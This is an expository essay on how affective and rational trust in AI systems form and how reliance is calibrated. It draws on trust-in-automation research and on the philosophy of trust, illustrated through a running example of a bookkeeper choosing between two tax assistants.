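# Affective and Rational Trust in AI Systems: How Each Forms and How Reliance Is Calibrated

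## What it means to trust a machine, and the two kinds of trust

Trust in AI systems is the attitude people take towards software that they depend on and cannot fully check. Researchers studied the same attitude towards autopilots, factory controllers and other automation long before chatbots existed, and they took most of their concepts from earlier work on trust between people. That work distinguishes two kinds of trust. Rational trust is based on the user's judgement, from evidence, that a system is competent and reliable, while affective trust is based on the user's feelings towards the system, such as liking, ease or a sense of being cared for. Either kind can lead a person to act on the system's output, but a system's pleasant manner is not evidence that its next answer will be right.

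Suppose a bookkeeper uses two AI assistants for questions about sales tax. One replies in a single curt line, and 95 of every 100 answers are correct. The other opens with a kind word and picks up where yesterday's chat left off, and 70 of every 100 answers are correct. She doesn't know these figures, so she can judge the assistants only by her experience with them and how she feels when she uses them.

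### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a machine or another human, as long as it acts on the person's behalf. The bookkeeper is uncertain because she can't tell from the answer alone whether it is correct, and vulnerable because a wrong figure may cost her firm a penalty. If she were asking out of idle curiosity and nothing depended on the answer, trust would hardly matter.

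Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness is what people can in fact count on the system to do, which in the example is the 95 and the 70. Researchers have also used "trustworthiness" for the user's impression of the system, so *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) separates "actual" from "perceived" trustworthiness. The two can differ widely. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that deceivers attract trust they don't deserve, and that people refuse trust to those who deserve it.

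*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) offers a rival definition from management research. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes trust from prediction, since employees can predict that a boss will always punish whoever brings bad news without trusting him with that news. It also restricts the definition to parties whom the truster sees as acting with volition, so applying it to a tax assistant takes some argument.

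Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues describe something closer to an intention. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue that the two definitions describe successive stages of one process. A driver may sincerely say she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, then stay on her usual road. On their account, she has a favourable attitude towards the system, weighs it against the risks she perceives, and ends up unwilling to follow the advice. In work on machines, it helps to reserve "trust" for the attitude, as Lee and See do, because this keeps what people think of a system distinct from what they do with it.

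### From belief to behaviour

To explain that gap, Lee and See borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. The bookkeeper believes that the curt assistant got last quarter's rates right. From this and similar beliefs she forms a favourable attitude, which is her trust. She then intends to use the assistant for this quarter's return, and finally she enters the figure it gives her. (Lee and See describe an attitude as an affective evaluation of beliefs, so on their view even rational trust has some feeling in it. What makes it rational is what it rests on.)

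The sequence can break at several points. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a person who highly trusts a system may still do the job herself when she perceives a high risk. The bookkeeper might trust the curt assistant with every routine query and still send the firm's largest return to a human accountant.

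People may also rely on systems they don't trust because they are short of time or because everyone else in the office uses them. Similarly, Mayer and colleagues note that an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, or if he has no alternative. If the bookkeeper's firm pays only for the friendly assistant and the filing deadline is at five o'clock, she may copy its answer even though she doubts it.

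This makes trust hard to measure. An experimenter who counts how often people follow a machine's advice is measuring reliance, and has to rule out deadlines, habit and lack of alternatives as explanations before calling it trust. Asking people "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures their attitude, as Wisniewski and colleagues observe, but doesn't show what they would do when something is at stake.

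### Two grounds for trusting

An early and influential source for the distinction between rational and affective trust is the sociology paper *Trust as a Social Reality*. In it, Lewis and Weigert (1985) argued that trust has a cognitive base, an emotional base and an expression in behaviour, and that the two bases mix in different proportions. On the cognitive side, people choose whom to trust, and in what respects, for what they take to be good reasons. Trust requires some knowledge, but complete knowledge would make it unnecessary, so it always involves a leap beyond the evidence. The emotional base is a bond between the parties, which is why betrayal provokes outrage as well as disappointment.

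Lewis and Weigert call trust "cognitive trust" when reasons dominate and "emotional trust" when feeling dominates. In their account, emotional trust without any reasons is blind faith, and cognitive trust without any feeling is cold prediction, which they do not count as trust. They also hypothesize that the stronger the feeling is relative to the reasons, the less a person's trust will weaken when the other party behaves badly.

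Ten years later the organisational psychologist Daniel McAllister built a questionnaire to measure the two separately, in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (1995). He recruited 80 students and alumni of an executive MBA programme in southern California. Each nominated two peers, one they worked with best and one they worked with less well, so that the sample would include both good and poor relationships. McAllister assembled 175 pairs from the replies of 194 managers and professionals. In each pair, a manager rated a peer, the peer reported separately on their own conduct, and someone senior to them usually supplied performance ratings.

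The trust questionnaire had 11 statements, which McAllister had narrowed from 48 using expert judges and a pretest. Respondents rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Six statements measured what he called cognition-based trust, such as "This person approaches his/her job with professionalism and dedication". Another of the six was about whether the peer's track record gave any reason to doubt their competence. The other five measured affect-based trust. Respondents rated, for example, whether they and the peer had "a sharing relationship", whether both would feel a sense of loss if a transfer separated them, and whether the peer would respond "constructively and caringly" to their problems.

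Managers' scores for cognition-based and affect-based trust in a peer correlated at .63, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Managers who thought a peer competent also tended to feel close to them. Still, a statistical model with two kinds of trust fitted the answers better than a model that merged them, and the two scores related differently to other measures. Superiors' ratings of the peer's performance correlated at .40 with cognition-based trust but only .18 with affect-based trust. Peers who reported taking a personal interest in the manager received more affect-based trust but no more cognition-based trust.

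McAllister also wrote statements about keeping watch on a colleague and preparing a backup in case they failed. Agreement with these statements was so strongly and negatively correlated with cognition-based trust that he could not separate the two statistically, so he dropped the statements from the analysis. For these managers, judging a colleague competent was almost the same as relying on them without checking.

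Contrary to his predictions, neither a peer's reliable performance, professional credentials nor shared ethnic background predicted cognition-based trust. The result for reliability may partly reflect the measure, since peers rated their own reliability and averaged 6.2 out of 7, which leaves little variation. The survey also took place at a single time, so it can't establish causation. Almost three quarters of the participants were highly educated men.

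Legood and colleagues make a more basic criticism in a 2023 critical review and meta-analysis. They advise researchers not to use McAllister's definition and measure of affect-based trust, because these don't adequately separate feeling from judgement. One statement in the scale describes feeling a sense of loss, which is an emotion, but another describes knowing that a colleague would respond caringly, which is a belief that a person could hold on excellent evidence. The distinction between the two grounds of trust still holds, but the .63 is harder to interpret, because some of the overlap may come from the statements rather than from the people.

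Like Lewis and Weigert, McAllister expected trust based on feeling to outlast the evidence for it. He proposed that some rational trust usually has to come first, that affective trust then builds on it, and that once affective trust is strong, people explain away a friend's lapses and no longer need their original reasons for trusting. His data could not test that last step, which remains a conjecture in both works and is the part of the theory with the most troubling implications for friendly AI assistants.

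### Two senses of "affective"

Philosophers and psychologists mean different things by "affective" trust. In psychology, the affect is in the person who trusts, as when the bookkeeper likes the friendly assistant and feels at ease with it. The philosophical account that Ryan sets out, drawing on Karen Jones and Annette Baier, is about the trusted person's motive. On this account, to trust someone is to expect them to act out of goodwill towards you and to respond favourably to the thought that you are counting on them. "Goodwill account" is a less confusing name for this view. Mayer and colleagues have a similar idea when they list benevolence, alongside ability and integrity, among the qualities that make someone trustworthy.

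Affective trust in the psychologists' sense can occur without affective trust in the philosophers' sense, and vice versa. The bookkeeper may enjoy the friendly assistant's company and feel better for using it, yet readily say that it is software and wishes her neither well nor ill. She then has affective trust only in the psychologists' sense. Conversely, a patient may intensely dislike a surgeon but be sure of his goodwill. McAllister's scale includes both, with a statement about a caring response that fits the philosophers' sense and one about a sense of loss that fits the psychologists' sense.

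Confusing the two senses leads to bad arguments. People can have feelings about machines even though machines have no goodwill, and those feelings are not evidence of goodwill. Ryan holds that nobody can properly trust a machine because machines lack goodwill, but that is a separate dispute.

### Overtrust, distrust, misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them, whether or not the person is suspicious of the system. If the bookkeeper expects both assistants to be right nine times in ten, she overtrusts the friendly one and slightly distrusts the curt one, even though she thinks well of it.

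Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding behaviours in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underutilisation. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

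Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which are more likely when designers ignore how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong, it will sound falsely about ten times for each real fault. Operators soon learn to ignore such an alarm. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it.

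Overtrust and distrust are attitudes, while misuse and disuse are behaviours, so the attitudes can occur without the behaviours, and the reverse. The bookkeeper who copies a doubtful answer just before five o'clock misuses the friendly assistant without overtrusting it. Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who judges her navigation system correctly but underrates her own knowledge of the roads, so she follows the system when she would have done better without it. Improving her view of the system would not correct this mistake.

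Suppose the bookkeeper relies only on rational trust. She checks a few dozen answers from each assistant against the official guidance, finds that the curt one is usually right, and sends it her tax questions. She uses the friendly one only where she can verify the reply. This works well if her evidence is good. Rational trust is based on evidence, but she can still judge that evidence badly. If she had tried only three questions on each, the friendly assistant could easily have scored as well or better, and she would have overtrusted it for reasons that seemed sound to her.

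If she relies on affective trust, she takes her questions to the friendly assistant because she likes using it. She checks its answers less because checking something she feels close to seems unnecessary or even a little rude. If Lewis and Weigert's hypothesis carries over to machines, she will also forgive its errors more readily. The result is misuse of the friendly assistant and disuse of the curt one. If the friendly assistant had been the accurate one, the same feelings would have led her by luck to the right choice.

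Most users presumably have some of each kind of trust, and which counts for more may depend on what they want from the system. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, a study of trust between people at work, found that high cognition-based trust could mostly substitute for high affect-based trust in intentions to rely on someone, but not in intentions to disclose things to them. If the same holds for machines, the bookkeeper might, without contradicting herself, take her tax figures from the curt assistant and tell the friendly one that she is afraid of losing her job. When she confides in it, a wrong answer matters less to her than what happens to the things she has said, which the 95 and the 70 do not measure.

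## Conceptual argument: can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

The bookkeeper who confides in the friendly assistant might say that she trusts it. Some philosophers think she would be mistaken about what kind of thing it is. In their view, people can rely on software, as they rely on a lift or an alarm clock, but it makes sense to trust only someone who could betray that trust.

The dispute matters outside philosophy because "trustworthy AI" is a term of European policy. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which helped inspire the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) quote his remark and try to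 answer it in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*.

### What the accounts require of the trusted party

According to the entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. They use "reliance" to mean, roughly, acting on the supposition that something will happen. People can rely on something despite having doubts, and they can rely on objects.

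The rational account adds nothing to reliance except a calculation. To trust someone is to estimate how likely they are to do what you want, weigh the possible gains and losses, and decide that they are a good bet. Why they would do it doesn't matter. (This is a theory of all trust, whereas the psychologists' "rational trust" is only one kind.)

Russell Hardin, whom philosophers often group with the rational account, requires more than predictable behaviour. He holds that a trustworthy person wants to maintain the relationship with you and therefore counts your interests among their own. A plumber who hopes for years of repeat business has this kind of reason to fix a leak properly. Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, similarly describes the dominant rational-choice account as holding that trust is rational when you have good reason to believe that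 acting trustworthily is in the other person's self-interest. Software with no interests would fail Hardin's test. A machine can satisfy the rational account only in its thinner version, where trust is a prediction about behaviour.

Annette Baier's goodwill account, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of goodwill. She imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they can rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, but they no longer trust the people around them. Similarly, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them.

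Karen Jones's 1996 version adds that the trusted party must respond favourably to the thought that you are counting on them. This explains why people sometimes find another person's trust unwelcome. They may mind the burden of being counted on, though not the optimism about their goodwill. Jones also wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that trusting someone restricts the inferences we draw about them and makes us interpret events selectively, so that others can fool us. This resembles Lewis and Weigert's hypothesis that strong feeling protects trust from bad news.

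Jones later gave up the goodwill account. She argued that goodwill is too narrow if it means friendly feeling, because people trust strangers and professionals who feel nothing particular for them. If it also covers conscientiousness and any other decent motive, it becomes a "meaningless catchall".

The normative account bases trust on what the trusted party ought to do rather than on goodwill. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. Richard Holton described trust as reliance from a "participant stance", in which we treat the other as a person who is answerable to us. Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment, and the entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with her example of lunch. If I depend on the food you happen to bring to work, I merely rely on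 you. If we eat together regularly and you have told me your plans for tomorrow, I may reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology when you turn up with nothing.

On the normative account, a trustworthy person must understand the expectation, be free to meet or breach it, and be someone others can appropriately blame. Freedom matters because a breach is sometimes right, as in Ryan's example of a friend who confides that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement.

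### The argument that AI fails the test

Ryan draws five components of trust from these accounts and asks whether AI can meet each one.

| Component | Rational account | Goodwill account | Normative account | Can AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other will do the task | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Belief that the other is competent to do it | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
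| Vulnerability to what the other does | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| Motive | Any or none | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | Only where any or none will do |

He sees little difficulty with the first three rows. Many people lack confidence in AI, but people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. Competence is a matter of engineering, and chess programs that were weak in the early 1990s now play superbly. People are also vulnerable to AI, since self-driving cars can injure their passengers and AI can harm people who never chose to use it.

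Ryan argues that only a full moral agent can betray someone, and that AI isn't one. To act out of goodwill, an agent must be able to feel something about the person who depends on it, and nothing matters to a system that consciously feels nothing. To act from a normative commitment, an agent must be able to take responsibility for what it does, and AI can't. AI therefore satisfies only the rational account, which describes a prediction from past behaviour and so amounts to reliance rather than trust. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but can't properly trust it, and that the term "reliable AI" should replace "trustworthy AI".

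Ryan's conclusion that AI cannot be trusted follows if trust requires both the possibility of betrayal and the right sort of motive. But when he introduces the five components of trust, he says that they come in degrees and that a relationship must have "many" of them to count as trust. AI has three. To exclude it, he needs the stronger claim that betrayal and motive are necessary, and the example he relies on for this claim comes from human relationships.

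### Betrayal and disappointment

Ryan takes the example of a sexist employer from the philosopher Nancy Potter. The employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women know this, and they can rely on decent treatment while the sanctions last. If he then treats them badly, they will be disappointed but not betrayed, because they never trusted him. On the rational account he is trustworthy because his record predicts his conduct, and Ryan takes this as a reason to reject the account.

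The example is convincing about the employer, but it works because he has a bad motive where a decent man would have a good one. On Ryan's view, a tax assistant has no motives of this kind. The example therefore shows that a bad motive rules out trust between people, but not that the absence of any motive rules out trust in a tool.

People sometimes feel betrayed by software, and users of one chatbot reported grief and anger when its maker withdrew the model they were used to. Ryan's fourth component is that the person "may feel betrayed" if the other fails. He means that betrayal must be an appropriate response, and says that we can only "justly" feel disappointed by a computer. If the component were only about what people feel, AI would meet it, because some users do feel betrayed. But their feelings don't show that betrayal is an appropriate response, and so don't refute him, since a person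 can feel betrayed by a friend who did nothing wrong.

On this defence, though, we can know that it is inappropriate to feel betrayed by a chatbot only if we already know that the chatbot has no relevant motives and bears no responsibility. The betrayal test therefore can't be separate evidence for the same conclusion. Not everyone accepts that trust always carries the risk of betrayal, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who leave a teenager in charge of the house, half expecting trouble, in the hope that their trust will make the teenager more responsible. If trouble comes, they will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed.

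Conceptual argument can settle whether an attitude fits its object, once the parties agree on what the object is like, but not how many people have the attitude or what they do because of it. Trust between people is an example. In *Trust Versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer note that people make themselves vulnerable to others even though this is unreasonable on a strict calculation of self-interest. From studies of economic games, they suggest that people trust partly because they believe they should. Experiments are needed to find out whether users feel any such duty towards a chatbot, and what they mean when they rate a machine's moral qualities on a questionnaire.

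### Trusting a machine as one trusts a rope

Mark Coeckelbergh describes these users in terms of how machines appear to them, without claiming that machines have feelings. He accepts that artefacts don't meet the criteria for trust between people, but robots can appear to us as "quasi-others", and then we may have "quasi-trust" or "virtual trust" in them. Ryan replies that this is misplaced trust, which misleads people about what AI can do and helps companies avoid responsibility.

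However, trust can be misplaced only if someone has placed it, so by replying this way Ryan concedes that some people do trust AI. His conclusion must be that they are making a mistake. Mark Alfano separates the two points in the blog post *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, writing that a person can feel an emotion of trust towards an artefact but probably can't have a trusting relationship with one.

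C. Thi Nguyen gives a more radical reply in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, denying that trust always needs an agent as its object. In the sense he describes, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. The person is disposed both to accept immediately that the thing will work and to set aside questions about whether to accept this. Ordinary doubts don't reopen the matter, though strong reasons can.

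A novice climber who worries about the rope she hangs from relies on it with her life but doesn't yet trust it. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope and can attend to the rock. Nguyen also describes his own experience after another driver hit him head-on. He relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could no longer stop watching them with suspicion. He concludes that he had lost his trust in them.

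Nguyen then suggests a reason why people say that objects have betrayed them, as earthquake survivors say of the ground. When we stop questioning a thing, we make it part of our own thinking and acting, as our memory and hands already are. When it fails, we feel as though part of us has failed. This feeling still isn't moral blame, and he doesn't claim that a rope can wrong anyone. He regards the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside the forms of trust in people that philosophers describe.

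This describes much everyday use of software well. The bookkeeper who pastes in the curt assistant's figure while thinking about something else has the unquestioning attitude, whatever she believes about its motives. She may have reached it by checking dozens of answers, in which case her trust is rational, or she may have slipped into it because the assistant was pleasant to use. Nguyen's account covers both cases, so it doesn't establish whether her trust is deserved. It does suggest that an attitude that deflects small doubts is riskier with an assistant whose accuracy varies by type of question than with a climbing rope, which behaves much the same from day to day.

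### Is "trustworthy" just another word for "reliable"?

If trust in a machine is only a prediction, then calling the machine trustworthy seems to mean no more than calling it reliable. Ryan accepts this, which is why he wants to drop the word. Zanotti and colleagues describe an attempt by Andrea Ferrario and others, writing about medical AI, to keep trust distinct from reliance. In Ferrario's account, a doctor at first only relies on a system, and revises her beliefs about its performance as she uses it and talks to colleagues. She trusts it when she stops collecting such information and still relies on it. This is close to McAllister's finding that managers who judged a colleague competent had almost by definition stopped checking on him.

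On Ferrario's account, the difference between trust and reliance lies in the doctor, since the machine may be the same before and after the doctor stops checking it. We can still call a machine "trustworthy", as distinct from just reliable, if it is reliable enough that a user would be right to stop checking it. How reliable it must be depends on the stakes. An assistant that gets 95 answers in 100 right may be trustworthy for routine queries but not for the firm's largest return.

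O'Neill gives a different reason for distinguishing trust from reliability. Competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they may reasonably differ over whether to trust him. Former enemies who sign a peace treaty trust each other despite their records. Such trust between people can be wise, partly because it may lead them to behave better. The bookkeeper's trust doesn't make a tax assistant more accurate, so if her trust goes beyond the evidence, it is overtrust.

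Replacing "trust" with "reliance" when talking about machines also creates a practical difficulty, since researchers would have one word for both the attitude and the behaviour. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* draws a related contrast between reliance, which we choose for practical reasons, and trust, which doesn't respond to practical reasons in that way. A five o'clock deadline gives the bookkeeper an excellent reason to rely on the friendly assistant, but no reason to believe that its figure is right. Lee and See's definition of trust marks this difference without requiring the system to have goodwill, and a researcher can use it while agreeing with everything Ryan says about machines and motives.

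Zanotti and colleagues prefer to keep the term "trustworthy AI" and give it more content. They propose two concepts of trust, one for people and one for AI systems. Both are based on reliability but also require an ethical element that gives people some assurance where they are vulnerable. If you ask a colleague to hold a rickety ladder, part of your assurance comes from her moral obligation not to let you fall. With AI, the assurance comes from features such as fairness, transparency, respect for the user's autonomy and human oversight. Trust in AI doesn't require goodwill on this account, so the term "trustworthy AI" avoids the charge of conceptual nonsense.

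One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer. It may perform very well in tests but much worse on dark skin, because the training data included too few patients with dark skin. This is a serious failing, but largely one of reliability. Opacity supports their case better, since a hospital might reasonably refuse a highly accurate system if nobody could reconstruct how it reached a wrong diagnosis or say who was responsible for it.

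The paper considers the objection that the concept of "reliance" could include these ethical requirements. It argues that reliance wouldn't capture the risk and vulnerability that go with trust, and that broadening the term might encourage people to treat ethics as a design problem for engineers. But the assurance it describes still differs from Jessie's, because her obligation is her own, whereas a medical system's fairness and oversight depend on what its developers and the hospital do.

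### From narrow AI to chatbots

Ryan restricted his claim to narrow AI, systems built for specific or limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. A current chatbot that drafts contracts, writes code and consoles its user doesn't fit that description, but his argument doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do. A system that could do every job but felt nothing and couldn't answer for its conduct would fail his test, just as a fraud detector does. The argument therefore applies to chatbots if its premises about feeling and responsibility are true of them.

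The premise about feeling is the more disputed of the two, and it contains two claims. The first is that AI systems feel nothing. Ryan supports this by saying that when AI imitates an emotion, it gives a "pre-defined and programmed response". This describes chatbots poorly, because their developers train them on huge amounts of text and can't fully trace how they arrive at an answer. But a learned response may be as unfelt as a scripted one, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. Zanotti and colleagues assume that present systems lack motivations and goodwill, and treat machines with consciousness and free will as conjecture.

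The other claim is that goodwill has to involve feeling. Georg Starke and co-authors accept that trust needs some kind of intention in the trusted party, but they define "intention" loosely enough that a machine might have one. If goodwill meant only a stable tendency to act for the user's benefit, developers could perhaps train a chatbot to have it and test whether they had succeeded. Jones's objection applies here, because "goodwill" defined so broadly might cover any well-designed product.

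Chatbots also raise a difficulty that fraud detectors don't, because they can produce sentences that look like commitments, such as "I'll keep this between us". On Hawley's account, a user who takes that sentence as a commitment and relies on it trusts the chatbot. Whether anyone has actually made a commitment to her depends on whether the company stands behind the sentence.

### Trusting the makers instead

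Ryan does not deny that people can trust the companies and individuals who make AI. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani had argued that trust can extend across a network of people and artificial agents, such as the auction site eBay. Ryan answers that eBay's users trust the company to protect them from fraud, but only rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest relevant products. Buechner and Tavani also discussed a passenger who resents an airline for bad service without resenting any particular member of staff. Ryan uses this example against them, arguing that the passenger trusts the organisation and that the example gives no reason to extend this trust to its software.

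Trusting the makers also keeps responsibility with them. Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to deserve the blame for what it does. Ryan answers that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car's own decision system caused it. He would see it as an advantage if liability made companies slower and more careful.

Sanford Goldberg extends the idea to our feelings about products, arguing that when a phone fails, our sense of betrayal is really directed at its manufacturer. Nguyen objects that the makers of machine-learning systems often can't understand or control what they have made, so a user's trust in the system can't consist wholly of trust in its makers. Nguyen also argues that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, not what its manufacturer intended.

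The bookkeeper has reason to think about both the company and the assistant. When she tells the friendly assistant that she is afraid of losing her job, what happens to that information depends largely on the company. The company can make her a promise, and she can blame it if it breaks that promise. Her tax figure is more a matter of reliability, as with the old rope, because even a company with excellent intentions can release an assistant that is wrong 30 times in 100.

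## Theoretical models of how trust in machines forms

Lee and See built their 2004 model of trust in automation around three kinds of information and the mental processes that turn them into trust. For example, a bookkeeper may know what a company intended its tax assistant to do, how the assistant finds a rate, or how often its answers have been right. Other models deal with what shapes people's trust before they use a system, how that trust changes as they get to know it, and why they misjudge the system.

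### Performance, process and purpose

Performance information is about what a system does, including how reliable it has been. Process information is about how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose information is about why its designers made it and whether they meant it for this kind of task. The bookkeeper using the curt assistant might have her own count of correct answers (performance), a help page explaining that it looks up each rate in the official tables (process), and the company's statement that it built the assistant for small firms' tax queries (purpose).

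These categories roughly correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues listed as bases for trust in people. The match is weakest for purpose, because a machine has no intentions of its own. Lee and See argue that automation still embodies its designers' intentions, and add that people may attribute motives to it once it has humanlike features such as speech. The bookkeeper can learn something about what the assistant is good for from its designers' intentions, but not from the motives she reads into a friendly voice.

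People also infer one kind of information from another. If the assistant gives the new rate on the day a tax changes, the bookkeeper may conclude it consults current tables. If she knows it was built for domestic sales tax, she may expect it to do badly on imports. Lee and See expect trust to fall when such inferences clash with what the user sees, as when a "tax specialist" gets a simple rate wrong.

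They also expect trust to be fragile when it has only one basis. If the bookkeeper knows only that the assistant has been right 40 times in a row, the first error undermines her only reason for trusting it. If she also knows how it works, she may be able to tell whether the error is likely to recur.

### How one piece of news affects trust

In Lee and See's model, people take in information through three processes. In the analytic process, they reason deliberately from evidence about probabilities, drawbacks and benefits. In the analogical process, they put a system in a category and trust it as much as they trust that category, or they rely on rules, reputation and gossip. In the affective process, they respond emotionally when a system meets or violates their expectations.

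Suppose a bookkeeper at another firm tells our bookkeeper that the friendly assistant gave him the wrong rate for a catering invoice and his firm had to pay a penalty. She has checked 20 of its answers herself and found 15 correct. If she reasons analytically, she might add his case to her own, which lowers the assistant's score from 75% to about 71%. She might then give his case less weight because people are more likely to pass on stories about penalties than about correct answers. She would also ask whether her firm has any catering invoices.

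The analogical process is quicker. She may group the assistant with "chatbots that make things up" and stop using it for tax, or with "products from a reputable accounting company" and keep using it. Hearsay can strongly affect this process. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

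The news also produces a feeling. If she is alarmed, she may check last month's answers for mistakes. If she is fond of the assistant, she may feel annoyed with the man, suppose that he phrased his question badly, and leave his case out of her count, which returns the score to 75%. Her affection has then changed the calculation, though a drop of four percentage points would probably have had little effect on how she felt. This is the asymmetry in Lee and See's model, where affect influences analysis more than the reverse.

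Much of their evidence for the importance of affect comes from gambling tasks. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason, but they gambled much worse than healthy people. Healthy participants' skin conductance changed before they made risky choices, which is a sign of emotion. They also began to avoid these choices before they could identify them as risky. Their feelings were useful because they came from earlier losses, whereas the bookkeeper's liking for a kind opening line doesn't come from any experience of the assistant's accuracy.

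It is uncertain how far findings about people apply to machines. Lee and See cite a study of brain activity during a cooperation game. Two regions were active after people cooperated with each other, but only one of them was active when a computer responded cooperatively.

### Trust and reliance as a loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop, because trust affects whether people use a system, and using it gives them information that changes their trust. Two colleagues who start with almost the same trust in a curt AI assistant can therefore end up relying on it to very different degrees. One trusts it just enough to try it, sees mostly correct answers and relies on it more. The other, who trusts it slightly less, never tries it, so he keeps looking up rates by hand and doesn't get the evidence that would change his mind.

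How easily people can escape this trap depends on the system. An operator can see how well an automatic controller runs a pump only by letting it run the pump. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust often doesn't recover fully after a controller improves. The bookkeeper, however, can ask the assistant a question and check its answer against the official tables without using the answer. If she does, she can find out that the assistant has improved before she relies on it.

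Trust also takes time to catch up with changes in a system. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe this delay. In its simplest form, such an equation is:

dT/dt = (L − T) / τ

T is the person's trust, L is the level that the system's current performance would eventually support, and τ is a time constant, which is larger for people whose trust adjusts more slowly. Suppose the bookkeeper's trust in the curt assistant is 80 on a 100-point scale when a faulty update reduces L to 40. If τ is five working days, her trust will be about 55 after five days and 45 after ten, and she will overtrust the assistant throughout. A time-series analysis of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on an automatic controller. That is impressive for such a simple equation, but a controller's faults are easier to see than a chatbot's.

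### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model sorts the influences on trust into three layers. They based it on a systematic review of 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. The review included only papers that reported an experiment in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and that measured how trust or a related behaviour varied with another factor.

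Zhang et al., who used the model to study trust in automated vehicles, describe the dispositional layer as a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, which depends on factors such as culture, age and gender. The situational layer covers circumstances such as task difficulty, risk, and the user's workload and mood. The learned layer is what the person has come to think of a particular system, from using it or from other sources.

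Under this model, there are three possible reasons why the bookkeeper trusts the curt assistant more than her colleague does. She may be more trusting of technology in general, be busier this week, or know more about the assistant. The model doesn't describe the mental steps from information to trust, as Lee and See's does. The review also ended years before today's chatbots and excluded uses without a goal, such as chatting for company.

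Four routes to trust fit into these layers. The first, propensity to trust, is a person's general tendency to trust, which researchers measure before the person encounters the system. It belongs to the dispositional layer with personality, age and culture, and together these produce the second, dispositional trust. The other two belong to the learned layer. Experiential trust comes from what the user has seen the system do, and knowledge-based trust comes from what the user knows or has been told about its workings, purpose and limits.

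These routes differ in where trust comes from. Rational and affective trust differ in what trust rests on, so each route can lead to either kind, as the bookkeeper's case illustrates:

| Route | How it might lead to rational trust | How it might lead to affective trust |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Most office software has worked for her, so she expects this to work | She feels at ease handing tasks to machines |
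| Other lasting characteristics | She grew up in a country with strict rules on faulty products and expects firms to test what they sell | She is sociable and enjoys the conversation |
| Experience | She has checked 40 answers and found 38 correct | After 40 pleasant chats she has grown fond of it |
| Knowledge | She has read that it looks up every rate in the official tables | She has read that its makers wanted to help small firms, and feels looked after |

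Affective trust can form sooner than rational trust. A warm greeting can make a user like an assistant within the first minute, before she has any evidence of its accuracy. Rational trust depends on that evidence, and checking 40 answers may take her a month.

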